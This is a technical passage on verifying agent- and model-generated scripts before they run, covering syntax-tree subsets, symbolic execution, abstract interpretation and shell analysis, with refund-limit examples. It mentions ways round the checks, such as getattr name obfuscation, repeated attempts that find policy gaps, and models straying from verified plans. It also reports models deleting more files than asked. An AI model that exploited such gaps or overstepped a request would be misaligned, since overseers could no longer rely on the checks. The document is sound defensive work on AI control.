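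### Keeping Python inside a subset

The shop may prefer to let people and models write ordinary Python, and to reject scripts that use features outside a safe subset. A checker can find these scripts by inspecting the syntax tree, which a parser builds from a program's text to record which expressions belong to which statements.

In *STELP*, Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) describe a system whose operator lists the permitted language constructs, packages, functions and tools, and can limit how deeply loops may nest. STELP compares the script's syntax tree with this configuration. If the script passes, STELP executes it statement by statement, with time limits and automatic retries for tool calls.

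To test STELP, the researchers took 164 small Python exercises and had a language model insert vulnerabilities into copies of them. After human review, they had 470 unsafe samples. STELP blocked all of these and allowed 98.1% of the safe samples. CodeShield, a checker from Meta that looks for known bad patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe samples and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

The comparison favours STELP, because Shinde and colleagues configured it with the smallest set of permissions that let the safe exercises run. New scripts would probably trigger more false alarms. Most of the unsafe samples were also easy to detect, because they called a function or imported a package that the exercises didn't need. A list of permitted functions would not catch a refund script that pays too much, because the script needs only `refund`, which has to be on the list.

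Part of STELP's protection comes from controlled execution. Its syntax check caught obvious infinite loops, but deadlocks and some other endless loops ran until the time limit. In one example, a script searches Wikipedia, adds something to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP stops the script at the forbidden line, after the first two steps have already run. For such scripts it works as a runtime monitor and, like other runtime monitors, leaves jobs half-finished.

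Checks on generated code can also be more specific to the task. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, audited 174 Python programs that a language model wrote to control a simulated steel-rolling mill. Before each pass through the rollers, the program sets how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The audit begins with 29 syntax-tree checks in eight groups. One group detects imports, file access and calls that run text as code. Others detect missing return statements, unguarded divisions, and programs that never read the mask, an array that marks which settings the mill currently permits. The whole audit, which also includes solver proofs and random tests, took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

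A syntax check can prove that a script doesn't contain a given construct. If a script has no `while` and no function definitions, and its `for` loops go only over finite lists that they don't change, it will finish as long as its tool calls do. Proving that the script never calls a certain tool is harder in Python, where `getattr(tools, "re" + "fund")` fetches `refund` without containing its name. A list of banned words is therefore weak protection, and it is safer to list what a script may use and reject everything else, including the built-in functions and hidden attributes that let Python code reach things it never names.

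Syntax checks are much weaker for properties that depend on values. The division check flagged 45% of the rolling programs, but whether a divisor can be zero depends on the inputs. Checking that a program refers to the mask doesn't show that it complies with the mask. A syntax check also can't show that two tests in different places are mutually exclusive.

The shop could make the subset so narrow that the checker can verify a script from its syntax alone. It could require every refund amount to be a literal number and every loop to go over the result of `fetch_orders(n)`, where `n` is also a literal number. The checker would then only have to multiply and add. Version C would pass because it pays at most 10 × $40 = $400. Version D would fail because its amounts come from the complaints, even though it tests the total before every payment.

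### What happens when users need more

CEL is a restricted language in which iteration is optional. Google's *Common Expression Language for Java* explains that macros support features that not every host wants, such as iteration over lists, without complicating the core language. Each host chooses which macros to enable. Evaluation time is guaranteed to be linear in the size of the expression and its input only if macros are off. Google's general claim that CEL runs in linear time is therefore true only of the language without macros.

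The slowdown can be enormous. Each extra `all` over a two-element list, nested inside the last, can double the work, so thirty levels can require more than a billion tests. Memory can grow even faster:

```
["foo", "bar"].map(x, [x + x, x + x]).map(x, [x + x, x + x])
```

Each `map` here makes the data four times as large. Ten in a row would turn the original six letters into about 6.3 million, and fifteen would turn them into about 6.4 billion. The expression would still have no unbounded loop and would be certain to end if the machine had enough memory.

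Hosts can respond by limiting how deeply macros may nest, or by turning them off. Google considers the ability to disable features important because a language update might otherwise add a computationally intensive feature that hosts can't refuse. Kubernetes also estimates the most computation some CEL rules could require before accepting them. If a rule goes through a list with no stated maximum length, Kubernetes treats the list as very long and may reject the rule. The rule's author can usually fix this by declaring a maximum length.

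Starlark's restrictions can also be relaxed, since its Go implementation has options that allow `while` loops and recursion. A host that turns them on loses the guarantee that scripts end, though it can set a maximum number of steps. Even the standard language, like LOOP, allows scripts that would take too long to finish in practice. At ten million iterations a second, three nested loops of a million iterations each would take about 3,200 years.

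When a language lacks a feature, users often get it from a helper function. CEL for Java comes with extensions for text, mathematics and local variables, and Kubernetes supplies the `sum` function that standard CEL lacks. Google makes the host application responsible for the computing resources used by any function it adds. A checker also needs a description of what each function does. Without one for `sum`, it can't prove that a list of refunds totals no more than $500, however simple the rest of the expression is.

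The steel-rolling programs had this problem, because the audit's translator could turn arithmetic, comparisons and conditionals into formulas for Z3, but not helper functions or most operations on arrays. Siboni and colleagues nevertheless report proofs of three safety properties for all 174 programs, for example that no pass makes the slab thinner than the target. They replaced the mask, an array of 501 permitted reductions, with the largest permitted reduction and showed that anything up to that number is safe. The simulator enforces the mask anyway, so these properties seem to hold more because of the mask than because of the programs. For another property, that a thicker slab should never get a smaller reduction, the translator couldn't handle the calculation in any of the programs.

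An earlier version of the translator did not account for this. When it couldn't translate an assignment, it kept the variable's old value. It therefore produced invalid proofs of the thickness property for 63 programs, including the one with the best results. That program specified a reduction of 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm, but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. The corrected translator treats such a variable as unknown and leaves the property to random tests. These tests found violations in 13 of the 174 programs, but missed the one in the best program.

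## Checking each path with a constraint solver

The rolling-mill audit and Google's verifier for CEL translate code into formulas for the SMT solver Z3. For a script that keeps a running total and pays out money as it goes, the usual method is symbolic execution, which dates from the mid-1970s. The checker steps through the script as an interpreter would, but uses a symbol for any value it doesn't know.

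### Running a script on symbols

Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016) explain the method in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*. For each path, the checker tracks the next statement, the value of every variable as an expression over the symbols, and the path condition. The path condition is the formula an input must satisfy for the script to take that path, and it starts as "true". An assignment changes the variable's expression. At a conditional, the checker splits the path in two and adds the test to one path condition and its negation to the other.

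When a path reaches an effect, such as a refund, the checker queries the solver for an input that satisfies the path condition and breaks the policy at that point. If the solver finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the effect is safe on that path.

In version B, `fetch_orders` returns two orders that the checker knows nothing about, so it writes *d*₁ and *d*₂ for whether they arrived damaged. The first conditional gives two paths, one with a refund of $300 and one with a refund of $100, and neither breaks the $500 limit. The second conditional splits each of them again:

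| Path condition | Total | Can this path break the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| *d*₁ and *d*₂ | $600 | Yes, if both orders are damaged |
| *d*₁ and not *d*₂ | $400 | No |
| not *d*₁ and *d*₂ | $400 | No |
| not *d*₁ and not *d*₂ | $200 | No |

The counterexample is a pair of damaged orders, and the shop can confirm it by running the script on them with a dummy `refund` tool. If the shop lowered the refund on damaged orders to $250, the totals would be $500, $350, $350 and $200. No query would then have a solution, so the checker would have proved that the script obeys the limit.

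Symbolic execution also avoids the false alarm about the script that refunds $300 on a damaged order and $250 on an undamaged one. The path that makes both refunds has the condition "damaged and not damaged". No input satisfies it, so the checker discards the path.

If the checker explores every path and the solver answers every query, symbolic execution misses no violations and raises no false alarms. Baldoni and colleagues think this is unlikely to work beyond small programs. Solvers can handle complicated formulas over hundreds of variables, but they struggle when a script multiplies variables together, as the polynomial script does. A sound checker has to reject the script if the solver can't answer a query.

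Tools that only look for bugs can be less strict. In concolic (concrete and symbolic) execution, the tool runs the program on a real input and records the path condition along the way. It then reverses one of the branch conditions and uses the solver to find an input that takes the other branch. According to Baldoni and colleagues, symbolic execution tools found nearly 30% of the bugs discovered by file fuzzing (testing a program on malformed files) during the development of Windows 7. But concolic execution can miss paths, so finding no bugs doesn't prove that the program has none.

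### Unrolling loops

Symbolic execution has no natural stopping point in a loop. One remedy is unrolling, which replaces the loop by a fixed number of copies of its body, each inside a test of whether the loop would still be running. With two copies, version C becomes:

```
if len(orders) > 0:
    approve(orders[0])
    refund(orders[0], 40)
    if len(orders) > 1:
        approve(orders[1])
        refund(orders[1], 40)
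        assert len(orders) <= 2
```

The last line is an unwinding assertion. It states that the loop has finished by that point, and the checker tries to prove it like any other property. If the proof succeeds, the copies of the loop body cover every run. If it fails, some run repeats the loop more times than the checker allowed for.

Two copies are too few for version C, but ten are enough because the postcondition of `fetch_orders(10)` guarantees at most ten orders, so the solver can't find a run with an eleventh. The unrolled script has 11 paths, with totals from $0 to $400, and all of them stay within the limit. According to the manual for CProver, whose tools include a checker for C programs, a successful unwinding assertion also gives a bound on running time. In version C, the assertion shows that the loop runs at most ten times.

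Unrolling loops up to a fixed bound is a form of bounded model checking, which Google says its CEL verifier uses. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe the method as "great for refutation". If a search finds no counterexample, the usual next step is to raise the bound and search again. Without the unwinding assertion, a clean result can be misleading. If a script loops through 10,000 log entries and then refunds $501, a checker that unrolls five iterations and ignores longer runs never reaches the refund.

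The loop in version D has no bound. Let *a*₁ be the amount of the first complaint. The script refunds it only if 0 + *a*₁ ≤ 500, so the solver searches for an amount that satisfies both *a*₁ ≤ 500 and *a*₁ > 500, and finds none. If the script pays the first complaint and goes on to the second, *a*₁ + *a*₂ would have to be both at most 500 and more than 500. The same contradiction occurs in every copy, so checking *k* copies proves that version D obeys the limit for up to *k* complaints.

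But the unwinding assertion fails for every *k*, because the solver can always supply a list of *k* + 1 complaints. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), which deals with packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents, has the same restriction in its main guarantee. Its solver search makes no assumptions about the model's output, but it rules out violations only in sessions up to a chosen length.

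The shop could make the proof complete by accepting at most *k* complaints per run. To cover any number of complaints, it needs a loop invariant, which is a statement that holds before the loop and stays true in every round.

Even with a cap on the number of complaints, a script can have too many paths to check. Each round of version D either pays or doesn't, so a run with 30 complaints can take any of 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 paths. Version C is much easier to check because its loop body has no conditional.

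### Merging paths

After a conditional, both paths continue from the same line, so the checker can combine them. In version B, the total after the first order becomes a single expression, "300 if *d*₁, otherwise 100". After the second order, the checker needs only one query:

(300 if *d*₁, otherwise 100) + (300 if *d*₂, otherwise 100) > 500

Thirty orders would add thirty terms to this sum instead of producing a billion paths. But the solver must then find which combinations of damaged orders matter. It can often rule out many at once. Checking even loop-free programs is NP-complete, though, so merging can't make every case easy.

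Merging also makes formulas larger. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (2023) explains that the merged path condition joins the old ones with "or", and that each variable may need an expression with a case for every path. If a loop leaves about *m* paths and later tests depend on a merged value, the formula can grow at least with the square of *m*. To address this, the paper finds regular patterns among the path conditions and replaces them with a single statement about all the cases, which made the analysis significantly faster in experiments. But merging doesn't remove the problem of too many paths, and *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) identifies constraint solving as the main bottleneck.

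### Generate, verify, then execute

Meijer's proposal to check a model's script before running it avoids some of these difficulties by making the script simple. The model writes a workflow in JSON, a common text format for structured data, which is already a syntax tree. Each step names a tool, its arguments, a label for the result and the next step. To summarise a user's inbox, for example, one step fetches the mail and labels it `emails_fetched`, the next passes that label to a summarising tool, and the last returns the summary. The checker can therefore trace which results go to which tools without analysing Python. Meijer suggests existing tools for the check, including Z3 for conditions on what a workflow does and taint rules for where data may go.

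In Meijer's example, a model asked to delete two text files deletes all of them, using a workflow that calls `delete_file("*.txt")`. Under the tool's postcondition, every file matching the pattern is gone afterwards, so the solver can't find a run in which either of the two requested files survives. If the workflow's postcondition also has a frame condition protecting all other files, the solver finds a counterexample, such as a folder that also contains `notes.txt`.

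The tool also needs a frame condition, stating that it leaves files that don't match the pattern alone. Without it, the checker would have to assume that `delete_file("foo.txt")` might delete something else, and would reject a workflow that correctly deletes the two files one at a time. Meijer writes out only the tool's frame condition, which isn't enough to reject the wildcard, because `notes.txt` matches the pattern.

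In *Return of the Theorem* (2026), Meijer presents a later version in which the model writes its plan in a logical language that reads like English. For example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a Chevrolet for $1. The plan and the dealer's rules each define a set of deals, and the solver looks for a deal that the plan allows but the rules don't. It finds the $1 sale, so the plan never runs.

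Meijer argues that models should be "guilty until proven safe", because a rejected plan is easy to replace. This is a good answer to the worry that false alarms make people ignore a checker, since a model can generate another plan. But repeated attempts also make it more likely that a model will find a gap in the policy, as it did with the wildcard.

Meijer reports no tests of the proposal, but *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tests a related system. A model writes a branching plan, and a program verifier called Dafny checks it before any tool call. For each step of the plan, the verifier records a formula describing what must be true there. It adds each branch's test to the formula and joins the formulas with "or" where branches meet. In one example, the policy allows an airline agent to cancel a booking only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown yet. The verifier rejects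 a plan that leaves out this check. It also rejects every plan with a cycle, so a plan can't jump back to an earlier step.

Across 207 tasks and four models, the full system had no policy violations, mostly because of its runtime monitor. On 50 airline tasks, the two models tested with and without each component had 13 and 27 violations when they followed unverified plans. With verification, they had 10 and 24, and both numbers fell to zero only with the monitor. Verification left most of the violations partly because another run of the model carries out the plan and can depart from it. The system also used some plans that had not passed verification within the allowed number of attempts. In Meijer's design, by contrast, an ordinary interpreter runs exactly the workflow that passed the check.

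### Checking Python written by agents

Meijer advises against Python altogether, because importing a module can run code that changes what `+` means. But models write a lot of Python, and some tools try to verify a restricted part of it.

ClauZ3, an experimental package whose version 0.2.1 appeared in October 2026, comes close to what the shop needs. An agent writes a Python program and attaches guarantees, such as a $500 limit on spending. If Z3 can prove the guarantees, the user sees them and decides whether to let the program run. The agent can only choose from guarantees that a trusted module defines and fill in fixed values such as the amount, so it can't invent a reassuring name for a guarantee that means very little.

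ClauZ3 runs both branches of every conditional symbolically and merges the results. It records each tool call as a fact, together with the condition under which the call happens. Version B would give four facts about refunds:

```
refund(first, 300)     when first.damaged
refund(first, 100)     when not first.damaged
refund(second, 300)    when second.damaged
refund(second, 100)    when not second.damaged
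```

Ten orders would give the script 1,024 paths but only twenty facts. ClauZ3's *Effect IR* explains that the guarantees refer only to these facts, so the rest of the check doesn't need the Python code. But because the facts have no order, it is hard to state that approval precedes every refund.

ClauZ3's *Symbolic Iteration* describes two ways of handling `for` loops. If the loop goes over a list written out in the program or a fixed range such as `range(5)`, ClauZ3 unrolls it. It can then add up the payments made in the loop and check the total against a limit. If the loop goes over the results of a database query, ClauZ3 runs the body once on an arbitrary row and treats the resulting facts as true of every row. This works for any number of rows, as long as the policy applies to each action separately. For example, ClauZ3 can prove that a newsletter script sends mail only to addresses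 from the customer table. A rule that no single refund may exceed $40 can be checked the same way.

The $500 limit doesn't, because it concerns a sum. ClauZ3 can't yet add up amounts over an unknown number of rows, so it couldn't prove the limit for version C, even though `fetch_orders` returns at most ten orders. Version D has another problem, because ClauZ3 doesn't allow a loop to carry a running total from one round to the next. ClauZ3 doesn't support `while` loops at all. One of its own test cases has a bounded `while` loop and a guarantee that holds, but ClauZ3 still refuses to run it. It reports such programs as "skipped" to distinguish them from programs for which it has found a counterexample, but it doesn't run either kind.

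Another package, provably, does accept some `while` loops. It checks Python functions against preconditions and postconditions, and unrolls loops for up to 256 iterations. One of its examples adds up the numbers from 1 to `n` and proves that the result is `n * (n + 1) // 2`. Nothing in the loop itself limits `n`, but the precondition states that it is at most 10. The payments in version C can take the same form:

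```
def total_refunds(n):      # precondition: 0 <= n <= 10
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        total = total + 40
        i = i + 1
    return total           # postcondition: result <= 500
```

If the precondition allowed 13 orders, the solver would find the counterexample `n = 13`, with a total of $520. If `n` had no upper limit, `provably` would reject the function with an error instead of reporting a partial result.

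The proof covers only what the function returns. According to provably's *Soundness*, the model excludes side effects, lists and strings, so provably can't check the calls to `refund`. The shop would have to check separately that the script pays exactly the amount the function calculates. The package also treats Python's decimal numbers as exact, although Python rounds them, so a proof about a total of exactly $500.00 might not hold when the script runs.

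*PyVeritas* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) instead has a language model translate Python into C, for which mature bounded model checkers already exist. The resulting proof is about the C program, so it may not apply to the original if the translation changes what the program does. The invalid proofs for the rolling mill had a similar problem.

### Councilman's verifier for generated code

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a verifier, Astrogator, on a larger set of generated programs. The programs are written in Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. The user confirms a formal request that reads almost like English, such as `create user with name=ansible`. Astrogator then runs both the request and the program symbolically, on a machine whose initial state is unknown, and compares the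 changes they make.

If a program loops over a known list, Astrogator runs the body for each element. If the list is unknown, it represents all the elements with one symbol and runs the body once. Councilman and colleagues admit this is imprecise but consider it good enough for Ansible, where loops are usually simple.

They asked six models to write ten programs for each of 21 tasks, which gave 1,260 programs. The researchers judged almost all of them by running them on test machines:

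| | Astrogator accepted | Astrogator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct programs | 277 (83%) | 57 (17%) |
| 926 incorrect programs | 70 (8%) | 856 (92%) |

Only 27% of the programs were correct, but the models were GPT-4 and five small open models, so this is weak evidence about models in late 2026. Astrogator's mistakes are more informative. Of the 57 correct programs it rejected, 39 used a valid approach that its database didn't list. For instance, the database gave only one location for a piece of software that can be in either of two places. The other 18 used features that Astrogator didn't support, and half of those ran shell commands.

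Of the 70 incorrect programs Astrogator accepted, 61 would have worked under assumptions that the test machines didn't meet. One task accounted for 49 of the 70. The user wanted to copy a file from one place to another on a remote machine, but the models' programs copied it from the controlling computer. Astrogator accepted these programs because the two source files might have had the same contents. It can report such assumptions to the user, but in the experiment these programs counted as accepted without anyone reviewing them.

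Seven more programs did things the user hadn't asked for. For example, when the task was to restart a computer if necessary, some programs restarted it every time. Astrogator allows additional actions because people leave out details, and a program may have to install a tool or create a folder first. The formal request specified when to restart the computer but didn't rule out restarting it otherwise. It lacked a frame condition, just like the request to delete two text files.

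## Approximating all runs at once with abstract interpretation

Symbolic execution keeps an exact formula for every variable, but it can't cover every run of version D of the refund script. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, gives up some exactness so that the analysis always ends. The checker runs the script on descriptions of sets of values, such as "between 0 and 500", and each description covers every run whose values fit it. *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) says that the aircraft, car and space industries routinely use such tools.

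### Rules for descriptions

An abstract domain is a kind of description together with rules for computing with it. In the interval domain, each variable has a lower and an upper bound, and the main rules are short:

- To add two variables, add their bounds: [*a*, *b*] + [*c*, *d*] = [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*].
- After a test, cut the interval to fit. If *x* is in [0, 900] and the script takes the branch for `x <= 500`, *x* is in [0, 500] there.
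- Where two branches meet, join their intervals by taking the smallest interval that contains both: [min(*a*, *c*), max(*b*, *d*)].
- At a loop, run the body, join the result with the description at the top of the loop, and repeat until a round changes nothing.

Each rule has to cover everything the statement can do. Write γ(*A*) for the set of values that fit a description *A*, *f* for the effect of a statement on a set of values, and *f*♯ for the rule that replaces it. The rule is sound if, for every description *A*,

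*f*(γ(*A*)) ⊆ γ(*f*♯(*A*)).

In words, if values fit the description before the statement, the values the statement produces from them fit the description after it. Miné explains that when all the rules are sound, "any property derived by the analyzer is true of all actual executions". This also applies to loops. Once a round of analysis changes nothing, the description at the top of the loop holds on entry and after every iteration, so the checker has found a loop invariant by itself.

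### What a join loses

To check the $500 limit, the checker adds a variable `paid`, which starts at 0 and grows with each refund. In version B, `paid` is 300 after the first order if it arrived damaged and 100 otherwise, so the join is [100, 300]. After the second order, `paid` is in [400, 600] if that order arrived damaged and [200, 400] otherwise, so the join is [200, 600]. The checker rejects the script because 600 is more than 500. The rejection is correct, since refunds for two damaged orders total $600.

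The analysis is cheap, because it needs only one join per order. But now suppose that both tests look at the first order:

```
if first.damaged:
    refund(first, 300)
else:
    refund(first, 100)

if first.damaged:
    refund(second, 100)
else:
    refund(second, 300)
```

Every run of this script pays exactly $400, but the interval analysis again gives [200, 600]. After the first join, the checker no longer records that a $300 payment goes with a damaged order, so it allows for a run that pays $300 twice. The result is the same for a script that breaks the policy and one that obeys it, and it includes no counterexample the shop could replay to find out which it has. The checker could keep separate descriptions for damaged and undamaged orders instead of joining them, but doing this at every conditional would mean checking every path again.

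### Widening and narrowing

With its counter written out and the approvals omitted, the loop in version C looks like this:

```
i = 0
while i < len(orders):         # at most ten orders
    refund(orders[i], 40)      # adds 40 to paid
    i = i + 1
```

The description at the top of the loop changes as follows:

| Rounds analysed | `i` | `paid` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 40] |
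| 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 80] |
| 10 | [0, 10] | [0, 400] |
| 11 | [0, 10] | [0, 440] |

The interval for `i` stops growing after ten rounds because the script enters the loop body only when `i` is at most 9. The interval for the total paid keeps growing because intervals can't record that $400 has been paid only when `i` is 10. The checker therefore allows for another round with $400 already paid, and then another with $440.

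Widening makes such an analysis terminate. The checker compares the old description with the new one and removes any bound that has changed. After one round, both `i` and `paid` become [0, ∞). Another round changes nothing, so the analysis stops. But because it has found no upper limit on `paid`, the checker rejects the script, even though the script never pays more than $400.

Narrowing recovers some of the lost precision. The checker runs the loop body again from the widened description, this time without widening, and replaces an infinite bound if it gets a finite one. The test again limits `i` to 9 inside the body, so `i` is at most 10 afterwards and its interval shrinks to [0, 10]. But no test limits `paid`, so its upper bound is still infinite after the body adds 40, and the false alarm remains.

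Widening would be unnecessary if the domain had only finitely many descriptions, such as intervals whose bounds come from a fixed list. *Comparing the Galois Connection and Widening/Narrowing Approaches to Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1992) shows that infinite domains with widening and narrowing are more powerful than finite ones. A list fixed in advance may lack a bound that a particular script needs.

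### Relations between variables

The fact missing from version C is `paid` = 40 × `i`. A relational domain can record facts like this, which link variables. The polyhedra domain, for instance, can describe the possible values with any set of linear inequalities. After one round of version C, the analysis joins the point where `i` and `paid` are both 0 with the point where they are 1 and 40. The smallest polyhedron containing both is the line segment between them, on which `paid` = 40 × `i` and 0 ≤ `i` ≤ 1.

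The second round extends the segment to `i` = 2. Widening then discards the inequality that no longer holds, `i` ≤ 1, and keeps the rest, including the equation. Narrowing restores the bound `i` ≤ 10. The equation and this bound together imply `paid` ≤ 400, so the checker accepts the script.

Such an analysis can find relations in more complicated loops too. *A Tutorial on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2005) gives an example in which one loop counts up inside another that counts down. The analysis finds that the two counters are equal whenever the inner loop ends, and that the outer counter is zero at the end of the program.

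More expressive domains cost more:

| Domain | What it records | Cost for *n* variables | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | Whether each variable is negative, zero or positive | Grows with *n* | `paid` is never negative |
| Intervals | Bounds on each variable | Grows with *n* | Each refund is between $0 and $40 |
| Difference bounds | Bounds on *x* and on *x* − *y* | Memory grows with *n*², time with *n*³ | There are no more refunds than orders |
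| Octagons | Bounds on *x*, *x* − *y* and *x* + *y* | As for difference bounds, but several times larger | `total + amount` is at most 500 |
| Polyhedra | Any linear inequality | Exponential in the worst case | `paid` = 40 × `i` |

Difference bounds and octagons can't express the relation in version C because they don't allow the factor of 40. They would be enough if each refund were $1.

Analysers for large programs mostly use the domains that need less computation. Astrée, an analyser for control software, has checked Airbus code of up to a million lines in about 40 hours with no alarms. According to Miné's *(Non-Relational) Numerical Abstract Domains*, it uses intervals, octagons and many other domains, but not polyhedra. PREVAIL, a verifier for eBPF programs, uses difference bounds. *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview of the field, attributes results like Astrée's to tools designed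 for specific families of programs and properties, so other programs may still produce false alarms. But a refund script is small, with perhaps five variables, so the shop can probably use polyhedra despite the extra computation.

### Why the wording of a test matters

The test in version D, `total + complaint.amount <= 500`, establishes what the proof needs, but intervals can't store it because they hold separate bounds for `total` and `complaint.amount`, with none for their sum. Since neither number is negative, the checker can conclude only that each is at most 500. When the script computes the sum again to update `total`, the checker adds the two intervals, gets [0, 1000] and reports a possible violation.

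A small change to the script removes the problem:

```
new_total = total + complaint.amount
if new_total <= 500:
    approve(complaint.order)
    refund(complaint.order, complaint.amount)
    total = new_total
```

The sum is now a variable with its own bounds. It starts the first round in [0, ∞), the test cuts it to [0, 500], and the last line copies that interval to `total`. A second round changes nothing, so two rounds of analysis cover any number of complaints. Octagons and polyhedra can record the test in its original form, so they don't need the rewrite.

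The timing of the widening also matters. If the checker widens after the first round, `total` becomes [0, ∞) at the top of the loop, and narrowing can't repair it. When the script refuses a complaint, it leaves `total` unchanged, so the infinite bound returns to the top of the loop. For results that narrowing can't improve, Halbwachs and Henry propose in *When the decreasing sequence fails?* keeping well-chosen parts of the result and restarting the analysis from there. Simpler remedies are to wait a few rounds before widening, or to widen first to constants that appear in the script, such as 500.

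Even then, the intervals bound only `total`, the script's own tally, while the policy applies to the money paid. A script that made each refund twice but added it to `total` once would have the same bound on `total`. The checker also has to prove that `paid` = `total`, which polyhedra can express but intervals can't.

### Static analysis of Unix shell scripts

The refund scripts do a little arithmetic and call four well-described tools. Ordinary scripts for the Unix shell, the command language of Linux and macOS, mostly handle text and files, and call other programs to do the work. In 2015, a script that updated the game service Steam on Linux deleted users' files because of these two lines:

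```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# more than 300 lines later
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is meant to find the folder that contains the script. It takes the path the user typed to start the script, removes everything from the last slash onwards, enters the resulting folder and prints its full path. If the user typed just `update.sh`, there is no slash, so `cd` tries to enter a folder called `update.sh` and fails. `STEAMROOT` is then empty, and the last line becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything the user has permission to delete.

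*From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposed an analysis that would catch such bugs and give guarantees about all possible executions. Many of the same researchers then built SaSh, a tool with a more modest aim. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues) explains that almost any shell script is dangerous in some environment. For example, if the Steam updater were in `/home`, it would delete every user's files there. A checker that accounted for all such cases would warn about most uses of `rm`.

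SaSh is therefore deliberately optimistic. It combines symbolic execution with an abstract domain for text, and it assumes commands succeed unless the script tests for failure. It also assumes that a command it has no description of does nothing, and by default unrolls loops only three times. These choices make it a bug finder, so a script that passes without a warning may still be unsafe.

SaSh works well as a bug finder. The researchers collected 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs. Six of the scripts involve Claude, including two that wiped a user's home directory. SaSh found 115 of the bugs within a minute per script, and its warnings disappeared on the corrected scripts. ShellCheck, a popular tool that looks for suspicious patterns in a script's text, flagged 42. This comparison probably overstates SaSh's advantage, because the researchers derived the eight kinds of bug it looks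 for from the same scripts. The 70 new bugs it found in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes, are better evidence.

The bug that SaSh missed was in a Debian installation script with an option to print a list of packages. After printing the list, the script deletes the folder the user named. Scripts are often meant to delete such folders, so SaSh doesn't warn about it by default. No analysis could determine whether the deletion is a bug without a policy that states which folders the script may delete.

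### Expansion, wildcards and outside commands

Before running a command, the shell rewrites it in a process called expansion. It replaces variables with their values and wildcards with the names of matching files, and splits unquoted text at spaces. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) warns that this can easily give a command too many or too few arguments. In `rm $1/usr`, for instance, `$1` stands for whatever the user supplied. If that text ends in a space, `/usr` becomes a separate argument, and the script deletes a folder the system needs.

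SaSh represents unknown text by how it begins, how it ends and how many pieces it may split into. For `$1/usr`, it records an unknown beginning, the ending `/usr` and one or more pieces, which is enough to detect the danger. SaSh treats a wildcard as unknown text with at least one piece because it doesn't look up which files exist.

SaSh also treats the result of arithmetic as unknown. If a shell version of the refund script kept its tally with `total=$((total + amount))`, SaSh would lose the value of `total` in every round of the loop. It therefore couldn't check the $500 limit, which even the interval domain can handle in the rewritten version D.

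Outside commands are harder still, because they are separate programs that can be written in any language, and the script's text doesn't show what they do. SaSh relies on descriptions that experts wrote by hand for a small set of commands. The 2025 proposal was to extract descriptions from the manuals with a language model and then test them by running the commands. *CARE* (2026) checks shell commands that AI agents are about to run. It decides the clear cases by static rules and has a model judge the rest, so there is no proof for the cases the model judges.

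Shell scripts also pass text from one command to the next. In *RT*, Li, Lazarek and colleagues describe each line of that text with a regular expression, a pattern such as `[0-9]+` for "one or more digits". Their checker computes a pattern for the lines a command can produce and tests whether the next command can handle all of them. If a script lists files and passes the names to `xargs cat`, which splits names at spaces, the checker reports a counterexample such as `./ book0.txt`.

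On 730 correct programs, RT raised 27 false alarms. It found 161 of 224 bugs, though a language model had written 120 of the buggy programs when asked for common mistakes. Sixteen of the false alarms came from approximation. In `cat ${input} | sort -n`, for example, the checker has no information about the input file, so it treats any line as possible and warns that some lines may not start with a number. Most of the missed bugs were in programs that produced output in the wrong format, which the checker couldn't detect without being given the right format. When the researchers added notes about the expected inputs and outputs, false alarms fell from 27 to 14 and missed bugs from 63 to 14.

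## Loop invariants and proofs supplied with the script

Abstract interpretation finds loop invariants automatically, but only those its domain can express. If the script's author, whether a person or a model, supplies the invariant, the checker only has to confirm that the loop preserves it and that it implies the policy.

### Hoare's rule for loops

In 1969, Tony Hoare published a set of rules for proving programs correct. They deal with claims of the form {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, which means that if *P* holds before the command *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then *Q* holds afterwards. For a loop that repeats *C* as long as a test *B* is true, the rule is:

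if {*I* and *B*} *C* {*I*}, then {*I*} while *B*: *C* {*I* and not *B*}.

Here *I* is the loop invariant. Suppose *P* holds before the loop and the script needs *Q* after it. *Learning from Mutants* (King and Koutavas, 2026) gives three conditions that the invariant must satisfy:

- Entry: *P* implies *I*.
- Preservation: if *I* and *B* hold and the body runs once, *I* holds again.
- Exit: *I* and "not *B*" together imply *Q*.

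Each of these conditions involves at most one round of the loop, but together they cover any number of rounds. If the invariant holds on entry and every round preserves it, it holds after one round, therefore after two, and so on.

In version D, let `paid` again stand for the money actually refunded. The invariant is

`paid` = `total` and `total` ≤ 500.

Before the loop starts, both amounts are 0. In each round, the script either refuses the complaint, which changes neither amount, or adds the complaint's amount to both. It adds the amount only after checking that `total + complaint.amount` is at most 500, so the two amounts stay equal and within the limit. When the loop ends, the script has therefore paid at most $500. The proof doesn't depend on the number of complaints, so it covers all the runs that unrolling couldn't reach.

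There is a catch, because Hoare's rule only makes claims about loops that finish:

```
while True:
    refund("order-17", 40)
```

This loop never ends, so the claim "after the loop, the script has paid at most $500" is trivially true, and the rule proves it. The shop should therefore attach the limit to the tool by giving `refund` the precondition `paid + amount <= 500`. The checker has to prove the precondition at every call, so the endless script fails the check. Version D passes because `paid` equals `total` and the script has just checked `total + complaint.amount` against the limit.

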